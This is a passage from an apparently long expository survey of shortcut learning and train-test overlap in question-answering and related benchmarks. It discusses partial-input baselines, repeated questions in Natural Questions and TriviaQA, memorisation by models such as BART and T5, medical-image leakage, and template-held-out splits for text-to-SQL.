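The last two rows make up a quarter of the sample, so Chen and colleagues estimated that the highest possible score was about 75%, apart from lucky guesses. Their network got 70 of the other 75 questions right, leaving almost no room for improvement. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) cites this analysis and suggests that its own combination of several models may also be very near the maximum.

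The estimate is based on only 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and later scores of 77% don't contradict it. Only two of the questions took more than one sentence to answer, which may be the more important result. The neural network was clearly better than the classifier at recognizing paraphrases, a real language skill but a much narrower one than the 2015 paper's title suggests.

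Four of the dataset's designers later criticized it in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018). They wrote that a news story usually has few prominent names, which favours systems that simply point to one of them.

### SQuAD: questions written by people

Paid workers wrote SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the answers in the text. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that their system scored 51.0 on F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, and that people scored 86.8. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, note that systems had by then passed the human scores on both SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0, which adds about 50,000 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

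### Scores without the question or the passage

A partial-input baseline is a system tested with part of the input removed. If it does much better than guessing, some of the questions don't require the missing part. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) complained that researchers often release datasets without reporting such a score, and measured it for several well-known datasets.

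They removed part of the input by randomizing it. For a passage-only system, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. For a question-only system, they kept the question and replaced the passage with random words, placing the possible answers among them where the task required it.

The bAbI row below gives the average score across the 20 tasks. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences from a story and chooses the word missing from the next sentence from ten options. In Who-did-What, it fills in a person's name missing from a news sentence, using another article about the same event.

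| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 87 | 35 | 62 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

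Systems given the passage but not the question scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. Two of those 14 tasks have only yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Other results are harder to attribute to guessing. Without the question, the system scored 86% on a task that requires combining two facts, 85% on counting and 100% on explaining or predicting what a character does. On combining three facts, it scored 60%, while the same kind of network scored 39% when given the question too.

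This is probably because the simulator generates the story and the question together, so the question can often be predicted from the story. In the task about characters' motives, for example, if the story has just mentioned that John is hungry, the question is likely to be about where he will go.

On the task that asks whether one object fits inside another, the system scored 91% without the story and 93% with it. If boxes are nearly always bigger than chocolates in the simulator, a system can learn the answer from the pair of objects alone, much as it can learn to match an answer to a template. These results don't refute the claim that the tasks are prerequisites, but they do mean that passing a task is not unequivocal evidence of the skill it is named after.

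In the Children's Book Test, grammar and common phrases often reveal a missing verb or preposition. The question-only system did slightly better on these questions than the system that also had the story. Repeated questions don't cause this, since every sentence comes from a book.

The codes in CNN seem to have worked, because a system given only the question scored just 25.6%. A system given only the passage scored 38.3%, not far above the 33.2% that Hermann and colleagues got by choosing the most frequent name, so it may have learned to do little more than that. Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-gap datasets they tested, and also praised SQuAD.

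### What the first words of a question give away

A less drastic test removes only part of the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave systems the full passage but only the first four, two or one words of each question in twelve datasets. If a question starts with "when" and the passage contains only one date, a system can answer without the rest of the question.

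In the first seven datasets, the system finds or writes an answer, and the scores measure how many words that answer shares with the reference. The last five are multiple-choice.

| Dataset | Full question | Four words | Two words | One word | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 | – |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences | 50.4 | 29.7 | 17.8 | 10.6 | – |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | – |
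| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 | – |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | – |
| MS MARCO | 36.4 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 21.7 | – |
| NarrativeQA | 43.7 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 | – |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 25 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 25 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 43.9 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 25 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.1 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 25 |

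The effect is uneven across the twelve datasets, though later papers tend to summarize it as showing that a few words solve large parts of all of them. In the first seven, the system could answer between 10% and 50% of the questions from two words of the question, counting an answer as correct if it scored at least half marks. On MCTest and ARC Challenge, it scored less than 10 points above guessing even with the full question, so its score had little room to fall, and those two results may reflect a weak system more than easy questions. On RACE, MCScript and ARC Easy, it scored well above guessing with the full question and kept more than half of that lead with only one word.

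QAngaroo is the clearest case of templated questions. Each question is an entry from a knowledge graph with a blank, such as the country of citizenship of Henry VI of England. The first "word" is the name of the relation, in this case country of citizenship. A system given only the relation, without the person or thing it applied to, scored 47.5, compared with 49.3 when given the full question.

SQuAD is different because people wrote its questions freely, so there is no fixed list of wordings to learn. A system given one word of the question scored only 14.9 points, almost the same as the 14.8 that Kaushik and Lipton measured with no usable question. With four words, the score rose to 44.6, partly because four words often include more than the question word.

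Word overlap between the question and the passage explains another part of the SQuAD score. For 76.3% of the questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The system scored 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. Sugawara and colleagues also examined 30 easy and 30 hard SQuAD questions by hand. Among the questions they considered valid, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones.

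This is to be expected, since workers who write a question with the paragraph in front of them tend to reuse its words. NarrativeQA has the lowest one-word score in the table. The workers who wrote its questions saw only a summary of each book or film script, and the website stopped them from copying text.

### Shuffled passages and wrong training answers

Sen and Saffari repeated this kind of test with BERT, a stronger system, on five datasets. They trained it on complete data and damaged only the test questions or passages. For comparison, they wrote a rule that uses only the first word of the question to pick an answer from the passage. It answers "who" with the first person in the passage, "when" with the first date, "where" with the first place, and "what" with the first organization, event or work of art.

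| Dataset (F1) | Complete input | Sentences shuffled | First word of question | No question | First-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The score of 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 with the question removed is misleading. About half the questions in that test set have no answer in the paragraph, so a system that declines every question scores about 50. Sen and Saffari attribute the high score mainly to these unanswerable questions.

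Unanswerable questions also complicate Sen and Saffari's comparison with earlier work. They suggest that BERT may rely on shortcuts more than older systems, because it scored 31.8 points on TriviaQA when given only one word of the question, while the system that Sugawara and colleagues tested scored 12.5. But Sen and Saffari included unanswerable questions in all five datasets, so BERT may have earned some of its 31.8 points by declining to answer.

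The figures for Natural Questions are more convincing. BERT scored 50.3 points when given one word of the question, 17.6 more than with no question, and even the simple rule reached 35.9. Knowing what type of answer to look for clearly helps a lot here. The passages average only about 96 words, so they may not contain many dates or people to choose from.

Shuffling the sentences of a passage destroys the order of events but leaves each sentence intact. It lowered scores on SQuAD 2.0 by only 5.1 points, which fits an earlier finding, cited by Sugawara and colleagues, that 92% of the answerable questions in SQuAD need only one sentence. Scores on TriviaQA, which has much longer passages, fell by 20 points.

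In a third test, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to half of BERT's answerable training questions with random pieces of the passage. BERT's score on answerable test questions in SQuAD 2.0 fell only from 78.5 to 73.9. With 90% of the answers replaced, it was still 32.1, which they take as a sign that some questions are trivial.

I don't think this follows.

Random wrong answers have no consistent pattern, so they largely cancel out, and thousands of correct examples remain even when 90% of the answers are wrong. The score on TriviaQA fell from 46.8 to 10.9 with half the answers wrong, possibly because that dataset is harder to learn from few examples.

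### MovieQA: half the questions without the film

MovieQA has 14,944 questions about 408 films, with five options each. Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) built it to test whether systems can follow a story in video clips, subtitles or scripts. The question writers worked from Wikipedia plot summaries because showing them whole films would have been slow and expensive. Other workers then added four wrong answers to each question.

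Tapaswi and colleagues checked whether the answer options in their dataset gave away the correct one. Random guessing scores 20%. Always choosing the longest option scored 25.3%, their best guessing rule scored 28.1%, and people who saw only the question and the options scored 27.6%. Since these scores were not far above chance, the options seemed to reveal fairly little.

Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, also scored 49.9% on the validation set without the film, subtitles or script. Their system uses word vectors, which a program learns from text so that words that appear near each other get similar vectors. It averages the word vectors for the question and for each option, then picks the option whose average best matches the question's. One question asks where a plane makes an emergency landing on the way to Las Vegas. The system chose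 Casper, Wyoming, from five American places, and the plot summary mentions Casper in the same sentence as the landing.

The word vectors were trained on the plot summaries of the films in the dataset, including the test films. When Jasani and colleagues left out the summaries of the test films, the score fell to between 18% and 20%, no better than guessing. So although the system had no access to the films, its word vectors carried information from the text the workers used to write the questions. Correct options contain words from that text more often than wrong ones do.

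"Half the questions" also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right. Its score is then

s = k + (1 − k) · g, which gives k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

With s = 49.9% and g = 20%, k is about 37%, which is still high for a test of film understanding. Adding the film didn't help. Jasani and colleagues gave the same word vectors to an existing system that can use video and subtitles, and it scored 48.9% with both and 50.0% with neither.

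### Answer habits in questions about photographs

In VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the shortcut is to give the most common answer to each type of question, such as "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a". Agrawal and colleagues, whom Sen and Saffari cite, found in 2016 that a system did well on VQA with only the first half of each question, which may be enough to prompt the common answer.

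Goyal and colleagues kept each question and asked workers to find a similar photograph for which the answer was different. If the answer to "Do you see a clock tower?" was "yes", the second photograph would show a similar scene without one. This roughly doubled the size of the dataset.

A system that ignores the photographs must give the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it gets at most one right and can't score above 50% on complete pairs. Each yes-or-no pair has exactly one "yes", so always answering "yes" to questions that start with "Do you see a" would score 50% instead of 87%.

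The workers couldn't find a suitable second photograph for every question, so some patterns in the answers remained. Goyal and colleagues found that entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly, rose by 56% when averaged over question types. Systems trained on the old version were less accurate on the new one, which suggests that they had relied on patterns in the answers.

### What a partial-input score can prove

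A high partial-input score proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a system with the full input uses it. On the Children's Book Test questions whose answers are names, the full system got 74.9% right and the question-only system 50.6%. Only the full system was right on somewhere between 24.3% and 49.4% of the questions, depending on how much the two systems' correct answers overlap. For the questions both got right, we can't tell from the scores whether the full system used the story or guessed from the question alone.

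A low score with part of the input missing doesn't prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. Matching words between question and passage requires both, so a test that removes one can't detect it. SQuAD could therefore look very good in Kaushik and Lipton's test even though shared words explain much of its score. A low score may also mean that nobody has found the shortcut yet. On MovieQA, the best score without the film rose from 28% to 50% in four years, though the questions hadn't changed.

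Sugawara and colleagues also scored the full system separately on easy and hard questions. They called a question hard if the system got no credit when given only two words of the question and the answer was not in the most similar sentence. On the hard questions in SQuAD, the F1 score dropped from 77.2 to 45.2. But they selected the hard questions using the same system they were scoring, which exaggerates the drop. On all five multiple-choice datasets, the system scored below random guessing on hard questions, with 4.3% on MCTest, because the selection had also removed questions the system had guessed correctly by luck.

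Sen and Saffari have better evidence that systems given the full input use words shared by the question and the passage. They gave BERT models questions that the passage doesn't answer. The more words a question shared with the passage, the less often the models recognized that it had no answer. Shared words should not mislead a system that understood the passage in this way. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) conclude in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* that even a human-level score on these datasets cannot prove that a system understands what it reads.

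Current language models complicate the test further because they are trained on so much text. A model that learned the plot summaries in training could answer many MovieQA questions without the film, as Jasani and colleagues' word vectors did, even if the questions' wording had no flaws. Its score without the source mixes memory, general knowledge and shortcuts.

Comparing a model's scores before and after training on the benchmark's own questions helps separate the patterns it learns from the benchmark from what it could already do. When Brown and colleagues did this in 2025, scores rose sharply on the template-based VSI-Bench, and that gain must have come from patterns in the benchmark. Scores barely changed on MMMU, where most questions are multiple-choice, which suggests that it has few such patterns left for the model to learn. The model may still answer some MMMU questions from memory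 or by ruling out unlikely options, as it could before the extra training.

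## Counting test questions that repeat training questions

Researchers have to compare the training and test sets to find repeated questions, because removing the passage or the question doesn't reveal them. Lewis and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 for three benchmarks that supply no passage, so a system has to search for the answer or recall it. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, and WebQuestions comes from a search engine's suggestions. All three split their questions at random, and none has exactly the same question in both sets.

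A program that looks for reworded questions makes mistakes in both directions, so people did the final check:

1. They drew 1,000 random test questions from each benchmark.
2. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions with a similar answer, meaning that the two answers matched or one contained the other.
3. Three experts read the lists and marked any training question that asked the same thing and had the same answer.
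4. If no training question had a similar answer, the test question counted as new.

Starting from the answers lets the experts find duplicates that share few words. This method misses duplicates whose recorded answers look different, so the true share of repeats is probably a little higher. Two experts separately labelled 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
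|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 79,168 | 78,785 | 3,778 |
| Test questions | 3,610 | 11,313 | 2,032 |
| Answer also occurs in training | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Question repeats a training question | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

The figures in the last row have a margin of error of about 3 points. In Natural Questions, a repeated test question had 2.8 duplicates in the training set on average. When Lewis and colleagues examined 100 repeated pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 involved more rewording, and 5 took real understanding to match, like the pair about Lindisfarne.

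### How the count depends on the definition

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports a much higher share, 81%, for a sample of 300 questions from ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that call for paragraph-long answers. ELI5's designers had already tried to remove repeats by comparing the words in the questions. Krishna and colleagues drew the sample from the validation set (another name for the development set), retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each question, and asked crowd workers whether each retrieved question was approximately the same as the validation question. They counted a validation question as a repeat if at least one of the seven was.

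This figure is much less certain than those of Lewis and colleagues. The crowd workers' agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the experts scored 0.85 on a similar scale. A program trained to recognize rewordings found repeats for only 46% of the same 300 questions. Krishna and colleagues checked the workers' labels themselves and noticed that the program often missed rewordings, so 46% is probably too low. But it's harder to tell whether two open-ended questions are the same than to compare two questions about a film's cast. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) confirms that ELI5 has substantial overlap, and reports that a newer version of the dataset has much less.

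A strict definition gives a far lower count. *Dr. Free* (2026), which trains a search system on questions it generates itself, compares 51,713 test questions from seven benchmarks with two training sets. A pair counts as a match if the questions share an answer and at least 60% of their distinct words. In the generated training set, 25 test questions had a match. The training set of Search-R1, an earlier system, had 1,108 matching pairs, or about one for every 47 test questions.

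The drop from 30% to 2% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because the 2% figure uses a stricter rule and the benchmarks and training sets differ. The stricter rule would miss one of the pairs that Lewis and colleagues list, "who has scored more goals in the premier league" and "most goals scored by a premier league player". Leaving out articles, these share 4 of 11 distinct words, or 36%. The comparison between the two training sets is more informative, because the same rule was applied to both.

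### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then sorted the test questions into groups and scored seven systems on each group. The first three systems in the table retrieve Wikipedia passages before answering, while T5-11B and BART answer without retrieving any text. The last two are nearest-neighbour baselines. The final column gives the number of points that repeated questions add to the overall score, which is the score on those questions multiplied by their share of the test, 0.325.

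| System (Natural Questions, exact match) | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer | Overall | Points from repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.4 | 23.2 |
| RAG | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 44.5 | 23.0 |
| DPR | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 41.3 | 22.6 |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| BART | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 26.5 | 22.0 |
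| Nearest neighbour, vectors | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 22.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, words | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 18.5 |

Repeated questions account for 83% of BART's score and 45% of Fusion-in-Decoder's, but they add almost the same number of points to both. Fusion-in-Decoder leads BART by 24.9 points overall, and only about one of those points comes from repeated questions. These questions make up a third of the test, yet they barely separate the two systems and make BART look much better than it is on new questions.

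T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, did best on repeated questions and poorly on the rest. Lewis and colleagues suggest that its size helps it store and recognize training questions. It also trained on the development set, which gave it about 10% more data than the other models had, so some questions counted as new may not have been new to it. In the published version of the study, Lewis and colleagues report that scores across all three benchmarks averaged 61 points higher on repeated questions than on non-repeated ones.

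### What a lookup program can do

The simpler nearest-neighbour baseline compares the words in two questions and gives rare words more weight. The better one compares vectors that a neural network computes from the questions, so it can match questions that share few words. It scored 28.9 on TriviaQA, where BART scored 26.7, and 26.4 on WebQuestions, where BART scored 27.4. On the repeated questions in both benchmarks it also beat DPR, although DPR can retrieve text from Wikipedia.

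The program still failed on about 30% of the repeated questions in Natural Questions. The experts could use the answer to find the duplicate, but the program is given only the question and may pick a different training question that looks more similar. It also fails if the same answer is worded differently in the training set, for example as "1972" instead of "December 1972".

A lookup program is limited by its store of answers. *PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021) enlarged the store to 65 million questions. The researchers used models to choose Wikipedia passages, pick out likely answers and write questions for them. Another system then tried to answer each question by searching Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded the question if its answer was different. With this store and a model to choose among the closest matches, lookup scored 47.7% on Natural Questions, more than RAG. It scored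 26.0% on questions whose answers were missing from the original training set, compared with zero for the earlier lookup programs.

A system that answers by lookup can still get new questions right. Models generated the 65 million questions from text in advance. BART's score is a problem because it had mostly stored the benchmark's own training set.

### Are repeated questions simply easier?

The gap between the groups would exaggerate the effect of repetition if the repeated questions were mostly about well-known facts, because a system might do better on those questions even if it had never trained on them.

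*FlexiSLM* (2026), which introduces a language model that listens and speaks, reports that 201 of the 553 questions in the benchmark SD-QA appear word for word in the model's training data. Most are short factual questions, such as what language Chechens speak. With those 201 questions removed, the model's score fell from 60 to 50. But six models from other developers also lost between 2 and 6 points, with Qwen3-Omni falling from 62 to 56. If those six had never seen the removed questions, roughly 2 to 6 of the 10 points that FlexiSLM lost could be explained by those questions being easier than the rest. The six models may have seen them, however, since the same questions occur in several public collections, and then the difference in difficulty would explain less.

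An experiment with BART shows the effect of memory more directly, because the test questions stay the same. Lewis, Wu and colleagues first trained BART on the 65 million generated questions together with the Natural Questions training set, then on Natural Questions alone.

| BART on Natural Questions | Before the final round | After the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 52.8 | 69.8 |
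| New question, known answer | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| New question, new answer | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Overall | 28.2 | 32.7 |

The facts were equally well known before and after the final round, so the ease of the repeated questions can't explain the 17-point rise in the model's score on them. The model's overall score rose by 4.5 points even though it got worse at both groups of new questions. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the final round made the model better at answering questions in general.

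Even before that round, however, BART scored 43 points higher on repeated questions than on those with new answers. By then it had already trained on the Natural Questions training set many times, mixed in with the generated questions, so the gap could reflect both memorization and the repeated questions being easier. I don't know of a result that fully separates the two for these benchmarks. Separating them would require a system that has never seen any version of the repeated questions, and such systems are hard to find now that models train on much of the web.

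The frequency of question patterns, a third possible explanation, doesn't account for the accuracy gap between repeated and new questions. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the names in each question with a placeholder, which left patterns such as "who plays [name] in [name]". Fusion-in-Decoder was more accurate on patterns that were common in training, but repeated and new questions had a similar mix of common and rare patterns.

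### New names and new combinations

Liu and colleagues also wanted to know what makes new questions hard. They used a program to break each question into its question word, verb, names and other details, then grouped the questions by how these parts appeared in the training questions. Four annotators checked the groups. A question is a new combination if all its parts occur in the training questions but never together in one question. For example, "when is the next scandal episode coming out" is a new combination if one training question is about the next episode of *Fairy Tail* and another mentions *Scandal*. A question has a new name if at least one name in it never occurs in the training questions.

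| System (Natural Questions, exact match) | Repeated question | New combination | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The two systems that answer from memory did worst on questions with new names, while the systems that retrieve passages did worse on new combinations of familiar parts than on new names.

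To test whether unfamiliar names affect answers, Liu and colleagues took 100 questions containing a name that was not in the training set and replaced it, in both the question and the passages, with one that was. Fusion-in-Decoder gave the same answer 73% of the time. An unfamiliar name seems to matter little when the passages explain who or what it refers to.

Very familiar names can lead to errors because they bring up many passages with plausible wrong answers. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, the system answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms, instead of 3.2 million. Some of these questions are also ambiguous, such as one about the average salary of a member of Congress, which depends on the year. The low scores on new combinations therefore partly reflect the kinds of things people ask about the United States, not only a failure to combine familiar parts.

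### When repeats are a fair part of a test

The best defence of these benchmarks is that real users also repeat questions. Lewis, Wu and colleagues built their store of 65 million questions to have answers ready for those people are likely to ask. In one arrangement, the lookup program itself answered 57% of the Natural Questions test questions and passed those on which it had low confidence to Fusion-in-Decoder. The combination was about twice as fast as Fusion-in-Decoder alone and one point more accurate. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) also argues that overlap is not necessarily bad.

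Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, applied a nearest-neighbour baseline to eleven datasets and found that text from real users overlaps more between training and test sets than text written to fixed rules or to fool a model. Copying the topic of the most similar training article classified 90% of news articles correctly, compared with 95% for a fully trained model. On WinoGrande, a reasoning test whose writers had to follow tight rules, copying scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. The news result is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks, because there were only four topics, and two articles about different football matches share a topic without repeating each other. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

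Even if repetition is natural, the right amount of it in a test depends on where people will use the system. Let r be the share of users' questions that repeat the training data. Replacing the test's own share with r in the weighted average gives the accuracy those users can expect. On repeated questions, T5-11B scored 77.2 and Fusion-in-Decoder 71.3. On all new questions combined, their scores work out to about 17 and 42. Fusion-in-Decoder is far ahead at the benchmark's share of 0.325, but the two would tie at r = 0.81, and T5-11B would be better above that.

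Repeats are a fair part of a test if the questions come from the people who will use the system and the share of repeats is close to what it will be in practice. Natural Questions comes closest to meeting these conditions because its questions are real searches. TriviaQA's repeats better reflect what quiz writers like to ask. The share of repeats also depends on the size of the training set, since a larger one will contain more of the questions that people ask later.

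The old answer must also still be correct. A system that memorized when the next episode of *Scandal* comes out will soon be wrong, but it will still be marked correct on a test set collected at the same time as the training set.

### Repeated patients in a medical benchmark

Some tests repeat the source of a training question's answer instead of the question itself. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks that ask questions about microscope images of tumours. Most of these images come from one public archive, so the researchers could trace patients by their identification codes. The training set of a model called WSI-LLaVA includes 92.3% of the patients in one widely used test and all of the patients in another.

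They compared the model's accuracy on patients it had trained on with its accuracy on the others.

| Questions | Patient in training | Patient not in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

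The differences of 3 to 8 points are plausible but far from certain. The model correctly answered 9 of the 14 microscopy questions about new patients, and one more correct answer would have nearly closed the gap. Even for the group of 58 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Zhang and colleagues admit that the size of the effect is imprecise, but they rely on the effect appearing in four groups they treat as independent. The groups don't look independent to me. The endometrial questions are part of the combined cancer group, and the 14 microscopy and 44 diagnosis questions add up to 58, so they are probably the same questions divided differently.

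### Why an unchanged score proves little

One check is to delete the repeated questions and score the system again. If the score falls, the repeats were probably raising it, though the FlexiSLM example shows that they may also have been easier. If the score stays the same, the benchmark may still be flawed.

A test set can contain many near-copies of training items without inflating scores. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 460 of the 1,600 test images in a popular collection of brain scans, or 28.8%, have a near-identical copy in the training set. The task is to classify tumours rather than answer questions, but the calculation is the same. They trained nine kinds of neural network and scored each on the test set with and without those images. On average, accuracy was 0.9 points higher without them.

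Deleting repeats leaves a score unchanged when a system does equally well on repeated and new items. This can happen if the networks did not memorize individual images, if the copied images were harder than the rest (which would hide any gain from memory), or if another shortcut raised the scores on both groups.

Vangala and colleagues found such a shortcut. The scans without tumours came from a different source than the scans with tumours, and the files differ in size, dimensions and compression. A program that used only these details told the two apart with 95.9% accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.7% on the same task, and the best network scored 98.9%. The networks aren't given the file details, but processing at each source may leave traces in the image. Deleting copies doesn't remove this shortcut. It also leaves different images of the same patient in both the training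 and test sets. Of the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 192 came from a patient who also had images in the training set.

Scores can also be similar on repeated and new questions because the metric can't tell good answers from bad ones. On ELI5, the system that Krishna and colleagues built scored 24.3 on repeated questions and 24.8 on new ones, but these scores don't show whether repetition improved its answers. The metric, ROUGE-L, only counts words that an answer shares, in the same order, with human-written answers. An answer that just copied the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two published systems. When Krishna and colleagues asked people to compare their system's answers with human ones, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% the system's, even though the human answers had the lower ROUGE-L score.

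Templates cause the same difficulty in question answering. Deleting every near-duplicate from MetaQA's test set would probably still leave scores close to 100%.

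## Testing with unseen templates and new wordings

To measure how much a system relies on templates shared by the training and test sets, researchers have to change the test while keeping the task the same. Deleting repeated questions doesn't measure this. Researchers can use a template-held-out split, in which no template appears in both sets, or they can leave the training data alone and change the test questions.

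| Change | What stays the same | Another possible reason for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole templates | The task and the source of the facts | The held-out templates are harder |
| Put new names and numbers into a question | The wording and the steps to the answer | The new numbers make the arithmetic harder |
| Reword a question | The facts and the right answer | The new wording is less clear |
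| Change the question or passage so that the old answer is wrong | Most of the words | The new version is odd or ambiguous |

Most of the disputes about these experiments concern the last column.

### Splitting by query instead of by question

The clearest results with held-out templates come from text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into SQL, the query language most databases use. "What states border Texas?" and "What states border Massachusetts?" share a query template because their SQL queries differ only in the state name. "Which states are next to Texas?" is worded differently but has the same template.

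Researchers used to split these datasets by question, so most query templates in the test set also occurred in training. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, argued that a system could do well by choosing from a list of known templates. They proposed splitting by query instead. A program replaces the names in each query with placeholders, groups the questions whose queries then match, and puts each group entirely in one set.

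To measure how well a system can do just by choosing from a list, they built one that works only that way. It works much like the template-matching system for SimpleQuestions, except that a neural network chooses a whole query template from the training set instead of a single relation. The system then fills the template's slots with the names from the question.

This template classifier can only produce queries on its list, so it always scores zero on a split by query. The table compares it with the best of five neural networks that write the query piece by piece. The best network sometimes differs between the two columns.

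| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template classifier, split by question | Best network, split by question | Best network, split by query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 2 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 11 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 6 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 40 |
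| IMDB (films) | 1.5 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 1.2 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, the classifier beat all five networks when the split was by question. Unlike the classifier, the networks can in principle combine parts of queries they have seen. For example, a network that can list Professor Smith's courses and can list the courses that meet on Fridays should be able to list Professor Smith's Friday courses, but the networks seldom managed this. One network had learned to do much the same thing as the classifier. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues examined its output on Advising with the split by query, 675 of 705 queries were, apart from the names, the right query for some other question in the dataset.

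The Restaurants results make it unlikely that the held-out templates were simply harder. That dataset has only 378 questions, so Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used each part as the test set in turn. Every question was therefore tested under both kinds of split, and the best score still fell from 100 to 11.

Results on the Academic dataset show that an unseen query template doesn't have to be difficult. Nearly every question in it has its own query, so the two splits are almost the same test, and the best network scored 74 even when it had seen none of the test queries. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect the network did well because the questions are simple and regular. They all begin with "return me", followed by what the user wants and perhaps a condition or two. IMDB and Yelp have just as little repetition, but the networks did badly on them under either split.

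### What counts as an unseen template

The result of such a split depends on when two templates count as the same, as with the template counts for MetaQA. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also tested a different system on ATIS and GeoQuery, with logical forms in place of SQL, and found that the kind of split made little difference. Logical forms follow the wording of a question more closely than SQL does. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. The researchers think this teaches a system to build queries from parts. It may also make the test easier, because a split by logical form can put one of these questions in training and the other in the test.

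The 2018 rule hides only names and numbers, so a query for the rivers in Florida and a query for the cities in Alabama count as different templates even if they have the same structure. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses a stricter rule that also hides the names of tables and columns, so queries with the same structure always go in the same set.

This rule would be hard to apply to WikiSQL, a collection of 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables. More than half of its queries share one structure, looking up one column where another column has a given value, so they would all have to go into the same set.

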